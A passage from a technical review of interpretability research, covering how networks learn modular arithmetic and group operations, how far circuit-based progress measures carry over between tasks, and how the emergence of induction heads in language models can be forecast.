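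The Fourier match, which relies on knowing about the waves, didn't give a sharper threshold than entropy. During the plateau, entropy fell by about 0.18 on average, and its value at grokking differed by up to 0.10 between seeds. The Fourier match rose by about 0.37, and its value at grokking differed by up to 0.21. For both measures, the largest difference between seeds was more than half the average change, so neither had a level at which grokking reliably occurred.

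The general signals are at least as good as the circuit measures at predicting when a network will generalise, and entropy may be slightly better. Researchers can also use the general signals where nobody knows the circuit, as Xu did on brackets and commands.

The circuit measures are better at showing what the network is learning. On addition modulo 41, entropy fell in both the transformer that grokked and the simpler network that didn't, and only the comparison with Fourier waves showed that the simpler network wasn't building the expected circuit. That comparison isn't possible on a task whose solution nobody has worked out, so a fall in entropy there could mean the network is either learning a rule or compressing what it has memorised.

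## Does what was learned on one algorithmic task carry over to another?

A circuit measure built for modular addition will work on a new task only if networks solve that task with a similar circuit. If they don't, researchers may still be able to build a new measure in the same way, or reuse some of the trained weights. Most of the evidence comes from tasks closely related to modular addition.

### Other moduli, depths and training sets

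Nanda and colleagues looked for Fourier multiplication in networks that differed from their main one. They again fitted cosine terms to the logits:

| Change from the main set-up | Networks | Key frequencies | Variance in the logits explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–90% of the pairs in the training set | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% |
| Modulo 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% |
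| Modulo 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% |
| Dropout in place of weight decay | 6 | 5–9 | 71.3–89.4% |

The account fits well when only the modulus changes. It fits less closely for networks with two layers or with dropout, which makes those cases harder to judge because other algorithms can produce similar logits. Networks trained on addition modulo 401 also generalised, but Nanda and colleagues list no fit for them. They plot excluded loss for only one two-layer run, where it changed fairly smoothly before the network grokked, much as it did with one layer.

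### From waves to matrices

Addition modulo 113 is a group operation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Fourier account to other groups by replacing waves with representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to every element of the group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of the element they combine to make. It is irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller representations.

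The six permutations of three objects form a group. If the objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation moves the triangle onto itself by a rotation of 0°, 120° or 240° or by one of three reflections. A different 2 × 2 matrix describes each movement, and the six matrices together form an irreducible representation of the group. A second irreducible representation assigns each permutation its sign, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The third and last assigns 1 to every permutation, so it carries no information.

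According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network combines a and b in three steps:

1. The embedding supplies the matrices for a and b.
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives the matrix for ab.
3. The output weights combine ab with the reverse of each candidate c and add up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix.

Mathematicians call this sum the character. If c is the right answer, its reverse exactly undoes ab, the triangle ends up where it started, and the character takes its highest value. For three objects, the scores are:

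| Candidate | Sign | Triangle | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The two others with the same sign | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The three with the opposite sign | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding the sign raises the margin from 2 to 3, although the sign alone is not enough to identify the right answer, because half of all permutations share it.

Modular addition fits the same scheme, with each frequency as a separate irreducible representation. At frequency w, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa, and the character for a candidate c is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice its score in the Fourier account.

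Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea most closely on a network with 128 neurons and no attention, trained on 40% of all pairs of permutations of five objects. The characters of just two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with them lowered the loss by 70%. Seven neurons represented the sign, 119 represented the standard representation and two never switched on. Removing the standard representation of ab, the product of the two input permutations, from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55.

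They then trained 56 networks on seven groups, with and without attention, and found the same signature in all of them.

### What varied between runs

The algorithm was more predictable than the representations a particular network would use. Across 50 random seeds, networks trained on permutations of five objects most often learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned more. None learned the six-dimensional representation, but some learned five-dimensional ones, so low dimension is only a rough guide to which representations a network will learn.

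The size of the weights doesn't determine which representation a network learns either. Chughtai and colleagues report that a second four-dimensional representation, the standard one multiplied by the sign, gives a lower loss than the standard one for the same weight norm, but networks learned it less often. If efficiency alone determined which circuit survived, as in Varma and colleagues' account, networks should have learned the second representation more often.

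These runs also show that it can be hard to say when a network generalises. In one of them, test loss fell, levelled off and then fell again after the network learned a five-dimensional representation around epoch 100,000. The grokking time of such a run could depend heavily on the chosen threshold. In further runs with 32 to 256 neurons, networks learned the sign early even when they never generalised. Predicting generalisation as soon as the first correct piece of the circuit appeared would have given false positives in those runs.

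### Rebuilding restricted loss

The original formula for restricted loss doesn't apply to permutations, but the same method works. Chughtai and colleagues computed restricted loss by keeping only the parts of the neurons' output that encode ab in the key representations, and excluded loss by removing those parts. Their main run showed the familiar phases. The network had memorised its training data by about epoch 2,000, after which excluded loss rose. Restricted loss had already started to fall by epoch 87,000, when test loss began its sudden drop.

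This version still takes the list of key representations from the finished network, but the hindsight problem is much milder. Permutations of five objects have only six informative irreducible representations, which gives 63 possible selections, so a researcher could compute restricted loss for all of them during a first run.

The rebuilt measure was least accurate on modular addition. Four transformers trained modulo 118 had an average test loss of 0.0000002, but their average restricted loss was 0.26. At least one of these networks must therefore have relied on the part of the neurons' output that the measure discards.

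### Do these networks really multiply matrices?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks stored representation matrices or multiplied them. They argue that the networks use cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another that leaves 1 in place. The permutations that send 1 to 5 are one of its cosets.

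Suppose ab means applying b and then a. Then ab sends 1 to 5 if b sends 1 to some place k and a sends k to 5. Two neurons can check this by assigning the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five places. The first takes the number of the place to which b sends 1 and subtracts the number of the place that a sends to 5. The result is zero exactly when the two places match. Since the neuron also outputs zero for negative results, the second neuron has to do the same calculation with the signs reversed. Both output zero only if ab sends 1 to 5. Pairs of neurons for all 25 combinations of start and end would identify ab completely.

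In 228 trained networks, Stander and colleagues found that nearly all neurons followed the cosets of some subgroup, most of them very closely. When they reversed the sign of the input from both permutations, accuracy stayed at 100%, but when they reversed only one, it fell to zero, as expected from the cancellation. Replacing the neurons' response with the absolute value lowered the average loss from 0.000002 to less than a billionth, because individual neurons then responded to the negative cases too.

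The last result is weaker evidence for cosets than it seems. Accuracy also stayed at 100% with the absolute value in He and colleagues' modular-addition networks, which use waves. Cosets can't explain the accuracy there, because the integers modulo a prime have no subgroups under addition except zero alone and the whole set.

Logits can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict nearly the same values. Suppose a network scores each candidate by the number of objects that the candidate and ab send to the same place. The right answer scores 5, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 3. The character of the standard representation is this count minus 1. The 25 yes-or-no answers about where ab sends each object are the entries of a permutation matrix, and the standard representation is constructed from such matrices. A network that tracks these cosets therefore has the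 information in the matrix, even if it never multiplies two matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combine the coset and representation accounts. They found that the matrices in trained networks rearrange a small set of vectors. For the standard representation of permutations of five objects, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron projects these vectors onto a single direction, so the input from either permutation can take only five values. Those values correspond to cosets, which is why neurons seem to follow cosets although their weights come from a representation.

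This explanation was tested by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program was three times as fast as trying every pair of inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may miss part of what the network does, or the calculated minimum may be much lower than the network's actual accuracy.

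### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition has more than one solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Fourier multiplication the "clock" algorithm and found a second, the "pizza", in transformers whose attention they had fixed at constant values. Both place the inputs a and b on circles. The clock adds their angles, which requires multiplication, while the pizza averages the two points.

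The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line gives the answer. The network still has to double the half-angle w(a+b)/2. It can do this almost perfectly with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons produce absolute values easily. The two algorithms give these scores:

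clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor lowers a pizza network's confidence when a and b are far apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, with different pairs opposite on each. A pizza network for addition modulo 59 got 32.8% of pairs right with its main circle alone and 91.4% with three circles, whereas a clock network got 100% with three.

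Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm is partly predictable before training. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers that mixed ordinary attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock and those with mostly constant attention learned the pizza, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. Some networks near the boundary may use both algorithms at once.

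Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by a strict test, and the share was between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. The rest placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work. This makes the claim by Nanda and colleagues look less general, though it doesn't contradict their two-layer results, which came from fitting waves to the logits of networks trained with different settings.

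*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the solutions networks learn for modular addition differ mainly in their details, and uses approximate cosets to describe them all as one abstract algorithm. Even if that is right, a measure calculated from particular waves can depend on those details.

### How restricted loss misreads a pizza network

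Restricted loss is computed from only the patterns that the clock algorithm uses. Applying it to a pizza network replaces the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| with its average, about 0.64, so every input pair (a, b) seems equally easy.

Suppose a network adds modulo 12 with one pizza circle at frequency 1. For 1 + 7, every candidate answer scores 0, so the network can only guess. The same is true of all 12 pairs whose numbers are 6 apart. After the restriction, the right answer to 1 + 7, which is 8, scores 0.63 and its two neighbours score 0.55, and the network gets all 144 pairs right. Someone who trusted the measure would conclude that the circuit was complete and that only leftover memorisation was causing the errors.

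A good fit between the clock formula and the logits doesn't rule out this mistake, as Sager and colleagues showed with artificial logits. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a real pizza network, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance, compared with 99% for the pizza formula.

### Measures for subtraction, multiplication and polynomials

Restricted loss can also be high for a network that has already solved its task. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97. Keeping only the key frequencies halved the loss on addition but raised it from 0.0000001 to 0.71 on subtraction, although the network had solved subtraction.

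This is surprising, because subtracting b is the same as adding 97 − b modulo 97. But these transformers use one embedding for both numbers, so they can't relabel b without also relabelling a, and have to treat the two differently in later layers. Furuta and colleagues saw an embedding much like the one for addition and a less symmetrical map from neurons to logits, which would fit this explanation.

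They propose two measures that don't require a list of key frequencies. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of frequencies that are strong, calculated separately for cosines and sines and then averaged. A cosine counts as strong if it is more than half as large as the largest cosine, and the same rule applies to sines. There are 48 frequencies modulo 97, so a network that uses five of them equally has an FFD of about 0.10, and one that uses all of them equally has an FFD of 1.

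Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) divides the smaller of the cosine and sine coefficients at each frequency by the larger, then averages the results. If every cosine coefficient is three times as large as its sine coefficient, FCR is 0.33. A low value means that one coefficient is much larger than the other at most frequencies.

The useful measure depends on the operation. In the embedding, Furuta and colleagues found:

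| Operation | FFD during grokking | FCR during grokking |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and a − b | falls | stays high |
| a × b | stays at 1 | falls |
| ab + b | falls | falls |
| aⁿ + bⁿ | falls more if n is odd | falls more if n is even |

The numbers a and −a give the same result when raised to an even power, so a network can give both the same embedding, which then contains only cosines. This probably explains the last row.

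Multiplication networks may still have a sparse circuit despite their constant FFD. Furuta and colleagues took the numbers in their natural order, whereas Sivasankar found waves in these networks when the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm. A circle in that order spreads over every ordinary frequency. Modulo 7, for example, the two coordinates of the slowest circle have the same combined strength at all three ordinary frequencies and contain only sines, while the next circle contains only cosines. A circuit with a few circles can therefore have a high FFD and a low FCR when the numbers are in the wrong order.

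Neither measure gave a clear advance warning, because whichever one responded turned at almost the same time as test accuracy levelled off. The timing of FFD also depends on the cut-off for what counts as strong. With a cut-off below one half, FFD began to fall on several operations only after test accuracy had reached 100%, and with a higher one it fell too early to be useful. Furuta and colleagues chose one half after comparing cut-offs. On a new operation, a forecaster would also have to know which of the two measures to watch.

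A network can grok without any change to its embedding. When Furuta and colleagues froze a random embedding at the start of training, networks still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. Because the embedding is frozen, its FFD and FCR stay constant throughout.

### Reusing trained weights

Furuta and colleagues tested whether the weights themselves carry over by taking parts of networks that had grokked one operation, freezing them and training the remaining parts on another operation. They transferred either the embedding or the body, meaning everything between the embedding and the unembedding. The table below gives the smallest share of the data with which the new network grokked within 300,000 steps. They tried shares from 30% to 90%, and "none" means that none of these was enough.

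| New task | From scratch | Addition embedding | Multiplication embedding | Addition body | Multiplication body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | none | 30% | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | none | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | none | none | none |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | 70% | none | none |
| a³ + ab | 90% | none | none | none | none |

Reused weights helped most on simple extensions of the original operation. An addition embedding made 2a + b easier to learn but prevented grokking on ab + b. Embeddings from addition sped up learning of subtraction, and vice versa, while embeddings from multiplication hindered both, even with 90% of the data. Models grokked all three operations with random embeddings, so a learned embedding can be worse than a random one.

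Transferring the network's body between addition and multiplication helped in either direction when data was scarce. This makes sense if both tasks use the same algorithm on differently arranged numbers, because the new network can learn the arrangement in its embedding.

The body of a subtraction network didn't help even when the new task was also subtraction. So failure to transfer doesn't show that two tasks need different algorithms. The new embedding may have been unable to adapt to frozen weights that were trained with a different embedding.

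Similar-looking formulas can differ in difficulty. Networks learned (a + b)² from 30% of the data, but needed 80% for a² + ab + b². Furuta and colleagues attribute the gap to the second formula not factorising into sums or differences of a and b. It does factorise modulo 97, as (a − 35b)(a − 61b), so the lack of any factorisation can't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that (a + b)² depends only on a + b, so a network can use its addition circuit and relabel the answers. The modulus also matters, since networks grokked a³ + ab modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113.

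Training on several operations at once sometimes worked better than freezing weights. With 30% of the data, a network trained only on a² + ab + b² didn't generalise, but it did better when it was also trained on a² + b² and (a + b)². However, a network trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication together needed more than 30% of the data to grok all three, although 30% was enough for each of them separately.

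### Abrupt change without grokking

Some of what carries over between tasks is the abruptness alone. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks outside modular arithmetic, first with new random examples at every step and then with a small fixed training set:

| Task | Fresh examples at every step | Small fixed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Add two five-digit numbers | abrupt drops, no grokking | grokking with 700 examples |
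| Predict a repeated stretch of a random sequence | abrupt drop, no grokking | grokking with 512 examples |
| Find the one number above 9 in a sequence and output it | abrupt drop, no grokking | grokking with 512 examples |

When a network trains on fresh examples, as in the sparse-parity runs of Barak and colleagues, it has little to memorise, so training and test loss fall suddenly at the same time. The two losses separate only when the training set is small enough to memorise. Limited data therefore explains why test loss falls long after the network has fitted the training data, while the suddenness of the fall comes from how the network learns the mechanism.

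An average can also hide such changes. In five-digit addition, the network learned the six digits of the answer in separate jumps. One jump, at around step 270, doesn't show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the previous one.

Nanda and colleagues didn't build progress measures for these tasks. Training on fresh examples would leave no memorised answers for excluded loss to isolate, and a delay law based on how quickly those answers fade would not apply. A forecast would have to predict when the mechanism itself forms.

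## Can the appearance of induction heads in language models be predicted?

Nanda and colleagues name three ways to extend progress measures to larger models: reverse engineering the whole model, as they did with the addition network; working out a circuit in a small model and using it to build a partial measure for larger ones; or finding measures that don't require humans to understand the model. Induction heads are the best test of the second approach, because researchers worked out how these heads operate in two-layer transformers and then looked for the same behaviour in much larger models.

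### How two heads complete a repeated phrase

Suppose a text begins "Anna Petrov met Anna", and each word is one token, the unit of text that a language model reads. The induction circuit predicts "Petrov" in two steps, which Barez and colleagues also describe:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "Petrov" now also holds the information "preceded by Anna".
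2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Anna" attends to the position that holds "preceded by Anna", and copies the token there, "Petrov", to the output.

The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on nonsense. The usual test for induction heads relies on this. Researchers give the model a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row and measure how much attention a head gives to the right place in the first copy. If α(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the prefix-matching score is

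(1/n) × the sum of α(i, i − n + 1) over all positions i in the second copy

With n = 50, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11. A head that always does this scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly scores close to 0.

Researchers can compute this score for every head at any checkpoint of a first training run, because the right position is the same for every model. Computing restricted loss, by contrast, requires information from the finished model.

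Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a passage. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that Olsson's team analysed 34 transformers, and that in every one with more than one layer the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed at the same time. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. In small attention-only models, removing the heads weakened in-context learning, which is evidence that they cause some of it.

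This change is abrupt, but it isn't grokking, because language models usually see most of their training text only once. As in the toy task with repeated sequences and fresh examples, forecasting the change requires predicting when the circuit itself will form.

### Why the change is abrupt

An induction head needs a previous-token head's output to find a match, but the previous-token head does little to help complete repeated sequences until another head reads that output. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) illustrate this mutual dependence with quantities that the model multiplies together.

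In the simplest version, the model learns two numbers, a and b, whose product should be 1. The loss is (1 − ab)²/2, and training changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab), so each number hardly moves while the other is small. If both start at 0.01, the product takes 3.5 units of training time to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. If both start at 0.001, the product takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from there to 0.9 still takes 2.2. If b is already 1, there is no plateau, and the product reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units.

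Singh and colleagues looked for such parts in a two-layer transformer without the layers of neurons that usually follow attention. Each training sequence contained two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then one of the pictures again, whose label the network had to predict. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network couldn't memorise them. It first learned to pick one of the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Later, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

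They then repeated the training with some parts of the circuit fixed in their correct form from the start, which they call clamping:

| Parts supplied from the start | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Abrupt, over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Abrupt, much as before |
| The whole previous-token step | Abrupt, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the answer | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 steps |
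| Previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth |

The abruptness therefore seems to come from three parts of the circuit developing together: the previous-token step, matching and copying. Using more kinds of character in the data slowed matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Each change delayed the whole circuit.

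Each part of the induction circuit learns much faster alone than the whole circuit does. Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers might therefore predict the effect of a change in the data by training the parts separately, without waiting for the full circuit to form. This forecast would be based on the circuit's internals, but they didn't test whether it correctly predicts when the circuit will form in a new run.

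### A forecast from two training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula that anyone can apply before training starts:

updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

An update is one training step, B is the batch size (the number of text sequences in each update) and C is the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). Multiplying by B × C gives the number of tokens the model has seen:

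tokens = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads appear after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size makes them appear after 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from each update when the update covers more text, though with diminishing returns.

They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size from 4 to 512 and the context size from 4 to 2,048. To estimate when induction heads appeared, they fitted three straight lines to the highest prefix-matching score at each checkpoint and used the first bend as the date. They then fitted the formula to 29 of these models and six from the public Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of parameters made no detectable difference to the number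 of updates before the heads appeared. But all six Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes, so the evidence for models above 350 million parameters comes from only one combination of the two.

The formula's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed token counts, but this is less impressive than it looks because both include B × C, the number of tokens per update, which varies enormously between models. In six settings that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three random seeds each, assuming that the heads always appear after the same number of updates would give a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, even though the actual number of updates varied 25-fold.

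A better test is how well the formula predicts the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, each on seven models, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. For the six settings with repeated seeds, it compares with the observed averages as follows:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
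| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The average error is about 19%, though the fit included one of the three seeds in each setting. Seeds with the same settings typically differed by 2% to 16%. Some of this agreement may be due to widely spaced checkpoints. With a batch size of 128, for example, the heads appeared at about 127 million tokens, and the nearest checkpoints were at 100 and 200 million.

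A later experiment allows a rough check of the formula on a different kind of model. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained 127-million-parameter transformers on another collection of web text, using 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. The formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words. They formed between about 15 and 30 million words into training, so the prediction was right to within a factor of two.

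The circuit only defines the event whose timing the formula predicts. The formula uses no measurements from inside the model, so it gives the same forecast for every seed and can't be updated during training. It also leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the runs that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves. Like the delay law for grokking, it is most useful for choosing settings or deciding when to save checkpoints.

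### Why longer contexts can also delay the heads

On some simpler tasks, a longer context delays induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model sees N items with their labels and must give the label of one of them. They found that three adjustable quantities account for the induction head, and proved that when only these three are trained, the time it takes to form grows with the square of N.

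Before training, attention spreads over the whole context, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the model retrieves. The model first learns to output this weak average, in time proportional to N. It then learns to match the item in question, using equally weak information about which item came before each label. The two weak signals multiply, so the gradient towards matching is proportional to 1/N². Sharp attention to the previous token develops last, and quickly, because the other two parts are already in place.

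Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, get a weaker dependence on a different task. Their sequences come from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the network predicts only the last state of a sequence, they find that the formation time grows as N/log N, where N is the sequence length. Doubling the context therefore has three different effects on the number of updates:

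| Source | Training data | Effect of doubling the context |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Items with labels | 4 times as many |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, from 256 to 512 states | About 1.8 times as many |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Web text | About 0.65 times as many |

Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference through three effects of a longer context. It makes the right token harder to find, but it also puts more tokens into each update and, in natural text, includes more repeated phrases. The last two effects seem to outweigh the first in their models. Knowing the circuit isn't enough to predict when it will form, because the data and the training method also matter. Gibson and colleagues confirmed their prediction in small transformers, but it didn't hold with more sophisticated optimisers and positional encodings.

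### Whether the heads form at all

An induction head completes repeated phrases, so it is useful only if the data contains repeats. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer, where repeated pairs of tokens are rare. To find out how much repetition is enough, they generated text from the statistics of real word pairs and varied two quantities. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability, P_B, is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as the first time.

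They trained 60 models and fitted a boundary between those that formed strong induction heads and those that didn't:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens reappear in this way, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form, and if only 1% do, about 89% of the time. The boundary uses no measurement from inside the model, but researchers knew which statistics to count because they knew what the circuit does. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the boundary to all 60 models, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

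Repetition also wasn't always enough. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from deliberate repeats, no head developed a high prefix-matching score, even when these repeats were very frequent and reliable. Close to the boundary, induction heads formed only if the text also resembled natural language in having a few very common tokens and groups of tokens that behave alike.

Gibson and colleagues show that a network can memorise its training data instead of forming a useful circuit. They trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A network could memorise the chains and recognise which one it was seeing, or use induction heads to estimate the next state from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. The networks memorised when there were few chains and formed induction heads when there were more than about 94. Close to this number,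 some networks formed the heads early and others hadn't formed them after 50,000 steps, even though they differed only in their random seed.

The outcome depended on which circuit developed first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the induction circuit, the number of chains needed roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier, it rose about tenfold. In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, by contrast, the speed at which circuits develop affects only how long generalisation is delayed, and the more efficient circuit eventually predominates.

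The order can also be the reverse of grokking. Networks trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains first generalised, then, with enough further training, memorised those chains and lost the ability to handle new ones. Detecting an induction head in such a run would correctly indicate that the network can generalise, but not that it will keep that ability.

### Signs before the heads appear

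The prefix-matching score is more useful for detecting induction heads than for forecasting them. Aoyama and colleagues found that the score always rises before a model's accuracy at completing repeats, but only slightly before. Other measurements change earlier than the score.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a two-layer model with 3 million parameters through training. It uses susceptibilities, which come from the same theory as the local learning coefficient. A head's susceptibility for a given token describes how slight changes to the head's weights affect both the overall loss and the probability of that token. If changes that raise the loss also tend to make the token less likely, the head probably helps to predict it.

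For tokens that complete a repeated pair, the average susceptibilities began to change slowly at around step 2,000 and changed rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Most of the rise in the prefix-matching score came later, between about steps 9,000 and 17,500. A measure of how strongly the induction heads read the previous-token heads' output also increased gradually from about step 2,000. This measure and the susceptibilities are the nearest equivalents here to restricted loss, because they show a circuit developing before its behaviour is obvious.

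The second measure uses hindsight, since researchers identified the heads in the trained model. But with eight heads in each layer, there are only 64 possible pairs, so researchers could track every pair during a first run. Wang and colleagues didn't set a warning threshold or test either measure on runs in which the circuit fails to form.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied larger models by measuring the effective number of directions in a head's output, a quantity closely related to spectral entropy. For the head that became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. The head showed almost no induction behaviour at 1.1 billion tokens, but a great deal by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. Across three models, the number rose one or two checkpoints before induction behaviour appeared in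 all ten final induction heads that Xu examined.

This rise could not have been used to predict induction specifically, because it also occurs before heads take on other roles. Xu selected the ten heads by their roles at the end of training, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

One of those other roles is the attention sink, a head that gives most of its attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers sometimes treat the emergence of induction heads and sinks as a single change in how models use attention. Xu compared when the two emerge in Pythia 1B and two other models of similar size, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

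The table gives the first checkpoint at which each model reached three milestones, in billions of tokens:

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three strong induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Sinks in 10% of heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| Sinks in 50% of heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |

In OLMo, attention sinks took 11 times as many tokens to spread to half of the heads as three induction heads took to form. In OLMoE, they took 21 times as many. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show which change began first.

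The size of the gap depends on measuring from when a model has three induction heads to when half of all its heads are sinks, which is 128 heads in OLMo and OLMoE. If the threshold were three heads for both, OLMoE would show no visible gap, because it already had about nine sinks at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. In OLMo, the gap would shrink to a factor of between two and five. Xu's results show that sinks become widespread long after induction heads form, but not that they always start to appear much later.

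The spread of sinks is also hard to forecast from the data alone. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same text, but the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo and rose gradually in OLMoE.

### Which heads take on the role

A forecast that induction heads will appear by a certain training step doesn't show which attention heads will become induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same starting weights, changing only the embeddings, the order of the data and the way they split text into tokens. The three runs had no induction heads in common. In modular addition, by contrast, the starting embedding gives some indication of which frequencies will survive.

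The set of induction heads keeps changing after it first forms. In each of Xu's models, of all the heads that were in the first or final set, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost almost all of their induction behaviour by the end of training.

When Xu removed one of OLMoE's former induction heads from the finished model, accuracy at completing repeats fell by 3 percentage points. The head had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which also helps the circuit. Pythia's former induction heads had become sinks, and removing them had no such effect. A score based only on the final copying pattern can therefore miss working parts of the circuit. Xu had only one training run of each model, so other runs might lose different heads.

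Researchers can decide where induction heads will form by putting a circuit in place beforehand. Fittschen and colleagues first trained a model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its embeddings, output layer and tokeniser and trained it again on other English text. The induction heads reappeared in almost the same places whichever random seed they used for the second round of training.

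They also copied only the circuit, including the whole first layer that supports it, into a model with otherwise random weights. After training on 30 million words, this model had about 79% of the fully pretrained model's advantage over a model trained from scratch. A circuit they built by hand, with no weights copied from a trained model, gave the full advantage. Its heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before training began.

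Earlier training on English reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by 45% after 10 million words of the second stage but by only about 1% after 300 million. The benefit faded because ordinary models soon learned the circuit themselves.

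## Have internal signals anticipated other sudden changes in language models?

Researchers could follow induction heads through a first training run because they already knew what these heads do. They understand few other abilities of language models that well. Usually they have only a partial signal, such as an attention pattern that seems related to the ability, and that signal may not change early enough to help predict when the ability will appear.

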